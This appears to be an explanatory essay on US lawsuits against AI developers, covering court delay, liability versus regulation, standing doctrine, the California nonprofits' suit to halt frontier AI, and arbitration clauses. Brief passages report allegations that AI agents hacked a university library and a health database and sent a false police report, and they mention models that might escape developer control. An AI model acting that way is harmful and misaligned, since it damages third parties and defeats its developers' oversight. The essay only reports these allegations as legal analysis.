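On 23 October the news publishers in the *Times* case filed a 76-page brief opposing summary judgment for OpenAI and Microsoft (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI filed 37 pages opposing the publishers' own motion (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). By early November the publishers, who now claim infringement of 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling, and OpenAI was citing 20 supporting briefs, including one from the US government (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The case is almost three years old, and an appeal is likely whoever wins.

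The government's brief fits Wilf-Townsend's prediction. Officials told the judge in the brief that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. But officials might have taken the same view in 2023, so the brief does not prove that the delay mattered.

The delay argument also applies to some suits more than others. It is strongest when a ruling would force a whole industry to change how it works, as an order against training on copyrighted text would. Nonprofits that want to stop new models face the same problem, and it gets worse each month as companies invest more. A judge has less reason to avoid ruling that a chatbot should have stopped encouraging a suicidal user, because that ruling would cost OpenAI money but leave its business intact. The user's family would still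 have to wait years to be paid.

Delay doesn't always favour AI companies. Wilf-Townsend expects some health care firms to avoid AI tools altogether because nobody knows who will be liable when one makes a mistake.

### When regulation works better than liability

Suppose courts were fast. There would still be harms that lawsuits handle badly, and the economist Steven Shavell worked out which ones four decades ago. Regulation here means rules that apply before anyone suffers harm, such as safety tests or licences. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that decide between the two:

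- who knows more about the risk, the company or the regulator;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- how likely it is to escape a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability. A company tends to understand its own product better than an official does, and a lawsuit costs money only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to inspect companies whether or not they cause harm. The other two conditions can favour regulation. If a company can't pay for the harm or will probably never be sued, the threat of damages is too weak to make it careful, but a regulator can still require precautions.

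Whether lawsuits or regulators are better suited to AI depends on the harm. When a chatbot injures a user, the victim is identifiable and the developer is usually rich enough to pay, as in an ordinary lawsuit. If an AI system slightly misleads millions of people, few of them will notice and fewer will sue. In a catastrophe, the company may be unable to pay. Developers know more about their models than officials do, but the models often surprise them too, so it is less clear than usual which side is better placed to judge the risks.

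Shavell's third condition is awkward for defenders of the procedural barriers. Strict standing rules and arbitration clauses make a company more likely to escape a suit over a real harm, which, by his reasoning, is an argument for stronger regulation.

Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one. In his model, regulation alone does not reduce risk correctly because the regulator lacks knowledge, and liability alone falls short because some companies escape suits or can't pay.

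### Harm larger than the company

Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. This problem led Weil to propose punitive damages for near misses. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies it in a model of accidents. To see the effect on a single precaution, suppose a developer can pay at most $100 billion and runs a 1% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safety measure would cut the risk to 0.5%. The measure is worth half a percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to society. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only half a percent of $100 billion, or $500 million. If the measure costs $2 billion, the developer will skip it.

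Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive in this example if a court would treat the measure as part of reasonable care. A developer who adopts it then owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so adopting it removes the whole 1% chance of losing $100 billion. That is worth $1 billion, still less than the measure's $2 billion cost. Weil would reply that courts rarely ask for precautions beyond industry practice, and where they don't, negligence gives no incentive to adopt the measure.

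The example already assumes that every victim sues and wins, so removing the procedural barriers would change nothing. Larger damages wouldn't help either, because the developer has run out of money. Limited assets also distort the decision to build the system at all. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause engage in a dangerous activity too often, because they keep the benefits and bear only part of the expected cost. His model concerns individuals, but he expected many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

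The $100 billion figure is fairly realistic. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in October 2026, before its share sale, along with roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Shareholders could also lose the value of the business, which raises the limit, although a catastrophe would probably destroy much of that value.

Insurance could cover the gap, but Anthropic has told investors that it may not. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, lists among the risks to the business that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). The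 nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning about the whole insurance industry, which concerns a lack of expertise as well as capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Companies list almost every risk they can think of in these filings, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because the company knows what its policies cover. Its insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, and that was an ordinary commercial loss compared with those in the warning.

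Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its charter requires its directors to weigh the responsible development of AI alongside shareholders' interests. But EconoTimes found a warning in the filing that delaying a model for more safety testing could hurt the company's competitive position.

### What supporters of lawsuits reply

Regulators can be slower than courts. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the federal workplace safety agency took more than seven years on average to issue a safety standard. The *Times* case looks quick by comparison. An AI rule that took seven years would apply to systems that did not exist when officials began writing it.

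Companies can also gain influence over the officials who oversee them, which economists call regulatory capture. A developer cares about the details of a rule and can afford lobbyists, while the public barely follows the process. Officials may also depend on the industry for expertise, and some hope to work there later. Juries are much harder to capture because each one meets for a single trial.

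The most practical reply is that the United States has few regulators with power over AI. The Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that deceive consumers, but no federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. He thinks Congress is unresponsive and the executive branch unreliable, and he expects the Supreme Court to weaken independent agencies. His alternatives include rules from existing agencies, clear legal safe harbours, and outside auditors, but most of these, unlike a private suit, need a legislature or an agency willing to act.

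Judges could also work faster. Wilf-Townsend thinks long timelines are not inevitable, even in complex cases, and wants judges to give more weight to a quick answer and less to gathering every fact first. Alsup did something like this in *Bartz*. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, Alsup ruled on fair use the following June, and the parties announced a settlement in September 2025. The *Times* has waited more than three times as long for a similar ruling, although its case involves more parties and claims.

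Even with a fast schedule, the authors did not get everything they wanted, because Alsup found that the training itself was fair use. Speed also has a drawback, since a judge who cuts discovery short will know less about how a model works, and discovery is one of the main reasons for bringing these suits. In the *Times* case, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If that is true, a faster schedule might have helped OpenAI by giving the publishers less time to find out.

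### Where the three views part

Supporters of lawsuits, defenders of the barriers and people who prefer regulators disagree partly about values, such as how much a judge should decide, but they also make different assumptions about how these suits go in practice.

Goldberg and Hansen believe that people with real injuries can already get into court. If most chatbot users and bystanders with serious claims do reach a judge, the barriers are working roughly as their defenders describe. But if arbitration clauses keep users out of court, or standing rules exclude people with a genuine stake, then Weil and others are right that developers avoid part of the cost of the harm they cause.

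Timing matters most to plaintiffs who want to prevent harm. Wilf-Townsend's argument is about final rulings, but a preliminary injunction can come within weeks. Anthropic quickly obtained one in 2026 against the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. A charity or an injured user may find it harder to get one, especially if the judge requires a large bond.

An order also helps only if the company obeys it, and defenders of the limits on contempt assume that companies generally obey clear orders. But a developer that expects to earn billions from a product might prefer to pay a fine or argue for months over what the order means, and then even a fast court would not help much. Regulators have the same problem when their penalties are small.

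Finally, the three views can be compared against the record of earlier litigation, since Americans have sued tobacco companies, data collectors and social media platforms for decades. Supporters of lawsuits expect those suits to have made companies more careful, Goldberg and Hansen expect them to have mostly enriched lawyers, and those who prefer regulators expect the real changes to have come from legislation. It's hard to tell which view is right, because a company that changes its conduct after a lawsuit has usually faced bad publicity and new laws as well.

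## Standing: who is allowed to sue

Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words to require that the plaintiff have a personal stake in the outcome. *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) gave the test its present form. The plaintiff must have suffered an injury or be about to suffer one, the defendant must have caused it, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it.

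In *Lujan*, wildlife groups objected to a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without checking whether they would harm endangered species. Two members described trips to see crocodiles in Egypt and elephants in Sri Lanka and said they hoped to go back. They had not bought tickets or set dates, so the Court found no imminent injury.

A plaintiff needs only plausible allegations of standing at the start of a case, but needs evidence by summary judgment and proof at trial. A company can therefore win on standing years into a case, even after a jury has found against it.

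### Harm that counts as an injury

Bodily harm and lost money almost always count as concrete injuries. Standing is harder to establish when a company broke a statute without doing much visible damage. Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a people-search website, under the federal credit-reporting law because its profile of him wrongly stated that he was well off, married and highly educated. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a statutory violation is not automatically a concrete injury. For example, it said, publishing the wrong zip code for someone would rarely harm them.

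*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how much money can depend on standing. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and put an alert on the files of those who matched. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him. A jury awarded damages to a class of 8,185 people, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million, or $4,921 each.

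The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to third parties could recover damages, because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had false alerts that stayed in a database, which the Court compared to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. At $4,921 each, the 1,853 would receive about $9 million, so the ruling cut what TransUnion owed by more than three quarters.

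AI systems can easily produce the same pattern. Suppose a company sells software that wrongly marks 8,000 job applicants as dishonest, and employers see the results for 1,800 of them. Those 1,800 could seek damages in federal court under *TransUnion*, but the rest probably could not, even though the company made the same mistake about all of them.

### Harm that has not happened yet

A person who expects to be harmed can ask for an injunction, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court required the future harm to be "certainly impending." Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a 2008 surveillance statute because they often spoke to foreigners whom the government was likely to watch. The Court counted five things that would have to happen before the plaintiffs would be harmed. For example, the government would have to choose the plaintiffs' contacts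 as targets, use this statute rather than another power, and get approval from a special court.

The plaintiffs also cited money they had already spent, such as on flights abroad to talk in person. The Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money out of fear of a harm that is not certainly impending. A little over three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed large-scale surveillance under the same statute. People worried about an AI developer's unreleased models have a similar problem, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how dangerous the models are.

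In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Court acknowledged that a "substantial risk" of harm has sometimes been enough for standing, and it has since used both that phrase and "certainly impending." In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), growers of conventional alfalfa could sue because bees might carry pollen to their crops from genetically engineered fields nearby. The cost of testing their seed also counted as an injury. The growers could point to a known mechanism, known distances and a market that would reject contaminated crops, while the plaintiffs in *Clapper* were speculating about secret decisions.

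### Cause and remedy

An injured person lacks standing if winning the lawsuit wouldn't help. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted Texas prosecutors to charge her child's father with failing to pay support. The Supreme Court held that she lacked standing because a successful prosecution would jail the father but not necessarily get her any money.

The main issue in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) was causation. Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged federal decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. None of the doctors prescribed it. They argued that they might have to treat other doctors' patients for complications, but the Supreme Court unanimously found that link too speculative.

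The medical groups also made a separate argument that matters more for AI. They said that spending time and money on studies, petitions and public education against the drug had drained resources from their other work. The Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". It had allowed a somewhat similar claim in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), where a landlord's staff lied to Black apartment-hunters working with a fair-housing group. But those lies directly damaged the group's service of advising people where they could live, whereas the medical groups could still do all their usual work.

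A group can also sue in federal court on behalf of its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. That does not help much when no member has an injury either.

### State courts and California's rule

Article III's standing requirements do not bind state courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), but many states use a similar test. North Carolina's highest court rejected that approach in 2021, when it let a former candidate sue over a campaign advertisement that lacked a legally required disclosure, without proof that the omission had hurt him. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, predicted that the majority's ruling would send class actions like that one to state courts.

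California once let almost anyone sue under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the general public. Voters ended that in 2004 with Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers were suing small businesses without an injured client. Private plaintiffs, unlike government lawyers, must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice.

The California Supreme Court has interpreted the economic-loss requirement generously. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), shoppers had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." The locks worked, but the shoppers could sue because they would not have bought them, or would have paid less, if the label had been accurate. Any real loss is enough, even an "identifiable trifle".

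*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) extended the rule to organisations that spend money opposing a company. Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors from its network if they sent too many patients to providers outside it. The association spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding, according to the opinion (*California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, FindLaw). It investigated the policy, wrote a three-page guide for doctors, dealt with Aetna on their behalf and asked state regulators to step in. It sued about two years after learning of the policy.

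The court rejected Aetna's argument that the association had simply chosen to fight a policy it disliked. Salaried staff would have received the same pay anyway, but the association had lost the use of their time for other projects, and Aetna could have foreseen that the state's main doctors' group would respond. The court still required an organisation to have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute and that the practice threatens. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing it doesn't count, so a group can't qualify merely by hiring a lawyer.

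| | Federal court | California's UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Concrete harm, including some that costs nothing | Lost money or property, however little |
| Cause | Traceable to the defendant | Lost "as a result of" the practice |
| Remedy | Must be likely to fix the harm | Not part of the standing test |
| Group suing over its members' injuries | Allowed if a member could sue | Not allowed |
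| Group's spending to oppose the defendant | Does not count by itself | Counts, except litigation costs |

The federal and California courts therefore reached opposite results on similar facts, since a guide for doctors and a letter to regulators are much like the petitions and public education in the mifepristone case. The California ruling, *Aetna*, came 11 months earlier and relied heavily on *Havens* and the federal decisions that followed it. California trial judges must still follow *Aetna* unless the state's highest court overrules it, because that court treated the federal cases as persuasive, not binding, and was interpreting a state statute, on which it has the last word. AI companies could argue that the court should now narrow its test to match the federal one, because Proposition 64 expressly borrowed the federal idea of injury.

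### The suit to halt frontier AI

The nonprofits that want to stop the development of more powerful AI sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026, and they probably chose that court because of *Aetna*. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The suit has seven defendants for five developers because it names both OpenAI's company and its foundation, and two SpaceX companies.

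The nonprofits are seeking two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day the suit was filed. The other would stop them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The UCL treats a violation of almost any other law as an unfair business practice, so the nonprofits have to identify conduct that is already unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they name:

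- AI systems that improve themselves recursively;
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers;
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits also call the conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or property of the community. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only for a special harm that the rest of the public does not share. Because the nonprofits bring the claim under the UCL, they may be able to rely on their own lost money instead.

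To support their case, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia police. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

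None of that gives the nonprofits standing, because the incidents mostly hurt other people. Their standing rests on their claim, reported by Swenson, that they diverted resources from planned work because of the harms that each company's models threaten. The Irreplaceable Education Fund in particular says it shifted resources from other work to AI risk. This is the *Aetna* theory, and it has a large advantage for the nonprofits. The spending has already happened, so they don't need to show that a catastrophe is close to get into court.

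The companies could ask when the spending took place, whether it was really preparation for the lawsuit, and what each group's mission was beforehand. Public Citizen has campaigned on consumer safety since 1971, but the Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI, so the companies may say that it has been doing its ordinary job. The lower court accepted a version of that argument in *Aetna*, but the California Supreme Court rejected it. The Alliance would still need to name work that it gave up.

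A harder problem for the nonprofits is tying their spending to each defendant. The doctors' association could point to one insurer's written policy, but the nonprofits have to show that they spent money because of both Meta's and OpenAI's practices. General alarm about AI may not be enough. The companies would have trouble calling the reaction unforeseeable, however, because their executives have warned the public about AI for years.

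Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits sued, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and no news outlet seems to have reported a response or ruling by early December.

State officials are seeking similar orders without having to overcome this standing problem, so their requests will remain even if the nonprofits lose on standing. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

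### Could the companies move the case to federal court?

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court, which lawyers call removal, if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. The companies have 30 days after receiving the complaint to do this, so the deadline cannot fall before 12 December 2026. All the companies that have received the complaint must agree to the move.

Removing the case to federal court will be difficult. The UCL is state law, and federal courts do not take a case just because it is nationally important or the defendant has a federal defence. The companies might argue that the claims depend on a federal statute, for instance if the nonprofits rely on the federal computer-crime law to show that hacking is unlawful. But California has its own computer-crime law, and a claim that can succeed on state law alone usually stays in state court. Defendants can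 also remove a case because the parties come from different states, but generally not when they are sued in their home state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. Some federal courts make an exception if the defendant removes the case before being served with the complaint.

If the companies found a way to move the case to federal court, the nonprofits would almost certainly lack standing there, but the companies could not use that to end the case. When a federal court finds that it lacks jurisdiction over a case removed from state court, the removal statute requires it to send the case back rather than dismiss it. The companies would also have to argue that the federal court had jurisdiction in order to remove the case, then argue that it did not.

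They might still gain time. In 2017, San Francisco and Oakland sued five oil companies in state court, alleging that their contribution to climate change was a public nuisance. The companies removed the cases to federal court, where Judge William Alsup dismissed them in 2018. An appeals court reversed in 2020, and Alsup sent the cases back to state court in 2022, five years after they were filed. If the nonprofits' case followed that path, the models they want to stop would be obsolete by the time a state judge considered the request.

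### Standing in AI data cases

Standing has already blocked claims over training data. Copyright owners who sue over copying itself rarely have trouble, because courts have recognised unauthorised copying as an injury for centuries. The disputes arise when plaintiffs rely on newer parts of copyright law, often because they cannot easily sue for copying.

Raw Story and AlterNet, two news websites, sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had stripped authors' names, titles and copyright notices from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids removing such information in some circumstances and sets damages of at least $2,500 per violation, so damages for 10,000 articles would be at least $25 million.

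Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024. The websites had not shown that anyone had seen their articles without the missing information, so in her view they lacked standing to seek damages for the same reason as the 6,332 people in *TransUnion*. They also lacked standing to seek an injunction, because ChatGPT draws on so much text that it was unlikely to reproduce one of their articles. McMahon thought their real grievance was OpenAI's unpaid use of the articles, which this part of the statute does not address. In April 2025 she refused to let them file a revised complaint.

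Another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, reached the opposite conclusion on a very similar claim by The Intercept, a news site. In February 2025 he explained that removing copyright information resembles copyright infringement closely enough to count as a concrete injury, whether or not ChatGPT ever repeats the article. McMahon had looked for harm in the chatbot's output, while Rakoff found it in what happened to the articles during training. Rakoff's approach seems to fit the statute better, since Congress wrote it to protect the information itself, but under *TransUnion* Congress cannot decide on its own that an injury is concrete.

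Programmers sued GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, alleging that its Copilot tool reproduced their code without the credit their licences require. In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar found that they could not seek damages, because none had shown Copilot copying their own code. But they could seek an injunction over the risk that it would, partly because GitHub's own research had found that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions contained long matches to training code. Raw Story had no such company measurement in its suit against OpenAI. When the programmers returned with examples of copying, Tigar let some of them seek damages too.

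Companies may soon challenge standing in lawsuits over scraping, the automated collection of web pages. Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), who work at Gibson Dunn, a law firm with many technology clients, recommend this to defendants in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Some plaintiffs allege only that a bot got past a login, paywall or similar barrier, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids. The federal appeals court that covers California allows such claims even when no copying follows. Vandevelde and colleagues argue that access without copying or financial loss resembles no traditional injury. They also note a practical benefit for defendants, that winning on standing ends the case before "costly and intrusive technical discovery begins".

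Courts had not squarely decided the point when the paper was written. A website owner could reply that getting past a lock is a lot like trespass, for which courts have long allowed suits without proof of damage. The owner could also show the cost of handling the bots' traffic, which would be an ordinary financial loss.

Losing on standing is more final in copyright cases than in most others, because only federal courts can hear claims under federal copyright statutes. Raw Story could not take its claim to a state court to avoid Article III, as the nonprofits can.

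### Can a risk of catastrophe be an injury?

The best option for a plaintiff who wants a federal court to prevent an AI disaster is to argue that the risk is itself an injury. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical. In the closest precedent, two men sued the US Department of Energy and others in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, fearing it would create a black hole. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010. It found that the alleged injury, which it described as "destruction of the earth", was too speculative and could not be traced to the US government, which had only helped to pay for the machine.

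AI plaintiffs have better evidence of danger than the collider plaintiffs had. Physicists overwhelmingly thought the collider was safe, and the people running it agreed. Several heads of AI companies, however, have said publicly that their own technology might kill a great many people, and their systems have already broken into other organisations' computers. It also doesn't matter much that everyone shares the danger. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court explained that a widely shared harm can still be concrete, such as when large numbers of people are hurt in the same mass accident.

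In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also let an environmental group sue over a small risk to its members. The group challenged a rule allowing continued use of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to get cancer as a result.

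Amodei's 25% estimate covers AI's future as a whole, including outcomes short of mass death. If only a fifth of it, 5%, is the chance that a given person dies, and that risk is spread evenly over 50 future models from all developers, each model adds 0.1%. That is still 200 times the risk in the ozone case.

But the cancer figure came from scientific modelling of a well-understood chemical, while Amodei was giving a personal guess. Other experts put the risk near zero, and a judge has no obvious way to choose between them. The catastrophe also depends on a chain of events much like the one in *Clapper*. The company has to build a more capable model, the model has to become dangerous, its safeguards have to fail, and people have to fail to stop it in time. If each step had a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%, but no one knows the real chances.

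Courts also worry about how far such reasoning could extend. Public Citizen, now one of the four nonprofits, challenged a federal rule on tyre-pressure monitors in 2007 because it would leave drivers at slightly higher risk. Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote *TransUnion* and the mifepristone ruling as a Supreme Court justice, was then an appeals judge in Washington. He warned that almost any government decision increases someone's risk a little. He required the group to show that the rule substantially increased the risk of harm and that the resulting probability of harm was substantial, which it failed to do.

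Even a judge who accepted that the danger was real might not be able to reduce it. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people wanted a court to make the federal government phase out fossil fuels. The appeals court agreed that climate change had injured some of them and that federal policy had contributed, but held that a plan of that size should be left to Congress and the president. An order against one AI developer would also leave the others free to continue. The nonprofits reduce this problem by suing five developers at once, but an order would not reach developers in China and elsewhere. Officials have also begun to act, though weakly. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026 calls for outside safety checks but sets no sanctions.

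A plaintiff in federal court probably does best to rely on a smaller harm that is happening now. People living near two planned nuclear plants did this in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), when they challenged a federal cap on what plant owners would have to pay after an accident. The Supreme Court let them sue because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation, and it did not decide whether the fear of a meltdown would have been enough. A business that can show AI agents are still attacking its computers would be in a similar position. It could then describe the larger danger when the judge decides what to order.

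Most federal judges would now reject a suit based only on the fear of an AI catastrophe. That could change if a developer's own tests put a specific and substantial probability on a specific system causing serious harm, because the court would no longer have to guess. The UCL only lets the nonprofits postpone this argument, since a San Francisco judge will want to know how likely the harm is before granting an injunction, and may require a bond if they ask for an early order. Pascal Hetzscholdt finds much of the nonprofits' safety evidence persuasive but considers the case for this specific injunction much more difficult (*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026).

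### What this means for the three plaintiffs

A chatbot user who sues over psychosis, hospital bills or lost wages should have little trouble establishing standing, because these are concrete injuries in any court. Whether the chatbot caused them may be disputed, but that is mostly a question for experts and a jury. The user may find it harder to get a court order to change the product. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages but not a ban on chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. A user who has stopped using ChatGPT is in much the same position in federal court.

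Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a user who paid $20 for a subscription has standing if they would not have paid knowing the risks, but a psychological injury isn't enough by itself. Someone who used the free version may have to show another financial loss, such as the cost of treatment. The UCL offers private plaintiffs only injunctions and the return of money, so the user still needs negligence or product liability law to get compensation for the injury.

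Bystanders can usually sue as well. California lets a dead person's estate and close family bring claims, which is how the Adams case began. An injury can be traceable to a company that predictably led someone else to cause it, though the developer will say that the other person did the harm. The woman whose ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT against her can also ask for a court order to stop the harassment if it is continuing, which the recovered user may not be able to do.

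Only the advocacy group faces a serious obstacle, and whether it can sue depends almost entirely on the court. In federal court, *Clapper* and the mifepristone case make standing hard to establish unless a member is in danger or the company has directly disrupted the group's work. A California court will probably let the group sue if it kept good records of what it spent before hiring lawyers. Legislators can change the standing rules for their own courts, and some privacy statutes already let people sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself.

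## Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

An arbitrator, often a retired judge, hears both sides and issues a binding decision, usually without a public hearing or a published opinion. Courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias, and normally not because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes an agreement to arbitrate as enforceable as any other contract. When a company moves to compel arbitration, the judge decides whether the customer agreed to the clause, whether the clause is valid and whether it covers the dispute. The lawsuit stops only if the company wins on all three points.

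Some contracts let the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration clause is valid, which the Supreme Court allowed in *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010). A customer who thinks the clause is unfair then has to persuade the arbitrator, whose authority depends on it. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, left that question to the courts in its 2023 terms, which the Central District of California (2026) quoted in a February ruling. OpenAI's current terms also leave it to the courts.

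### Why small claims disappear

Most arbitration clauses come with a class-action waiver, and for small claims the waiver matters more than the arbitration requirement. Devin Rose is suing xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, over SuperGrok, the paid version of its Grok chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports his allegations that he bought one month for $30, could not cancel, and paid another $30 in each of the next three months, losing $90.

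As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 subscribers each lost $90, and proving that the sign-up process misled people would cost $200,000 in lawyers' and experts' time.

| | Rose alone | 100,000 subscribers together |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | $90 | $9 million |
| Cost of proving the case | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per person | $200,000 | $2 |

The subscribers could fund the case together with about 2% of what they stood to win, but nearly all of them would give up if they had to pursue it alone. If one in a thousand pursued a simple claim without an expert and won, xAI would pay $9,000 and keep the rest of the $9 million. Some statutes help by making a losing company pay the winner's lawyer, but federal courts rarely make the loser pay for the winner's expert.

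The Supreme Court has accepted this result twice. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T after it charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. California's courts refused to enforce most class-action waivers in consumer contracts when the sums were small. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides that rule, because class procedures make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for the company. Under AT&T's unusually generous clause, the company paid the costs of any claim that was not frivolous and promised at least $7,500 to a customer whose award exceeded its last offer. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that no rational lawyer would take the case for a share of $30.22.

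*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) is closer to what an AI plaintiff might face, because it was about the cost of experts. Merchants accused American Express of using its market power to charge them high fees. Proving this required an economic study costing at least several hundred thousand dollars, and no merchant could recover more than $38,549. The Court enforced the class-action waiver 5–3, reasoning that the merchants still had the right to bring their claims even if doing so was not worth the expense. A small business that lost $30,000 to a faulty AI agent could be in the same position.

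A company that loses a motion to compel arbitration can appeal immediately, while a customer who loses usually has to finish the arbitration first. In *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), Abraham Bielski sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase after a scammer took more than $30,000 from his account. The trial judge refused to send the suit to arbitration, and Coinbase appealed. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a federal judge must pause the rest of the case until such an appeal ends. The appeal can take a year or more, and the plaintiff gets no discovery in the meantime. California passed a law in 2023 that lets its own trial courts continue with cases during these appeals.

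### What AI companies put in their terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require arbitration of almost any claim, including one that arose before the terms existed. A user must first notify the company through an online form and wait up to 60 days for a settlement. The case then goes to National Arbitration and Mediation, a private provider, normally by video. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. If OpenAI changes its arbitration terms, users can reject the change within 30 days, but they remain bound by the previous version. They can also use small claims court.

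Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain neither an arbitration clause nor a class-action waiver, and send disputes to the courts in San Francisco. That version was still in force in late October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Consumer Terms*. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a proposed class action alleges Anthropic exaggerated how much use its top subscriptions allow, and that a judge has let part of it proceed in court. The terms favour Anthropic in other ways, such as preventing users from demanding that the company post a bond when it seeks a court order against them for misusing the service.

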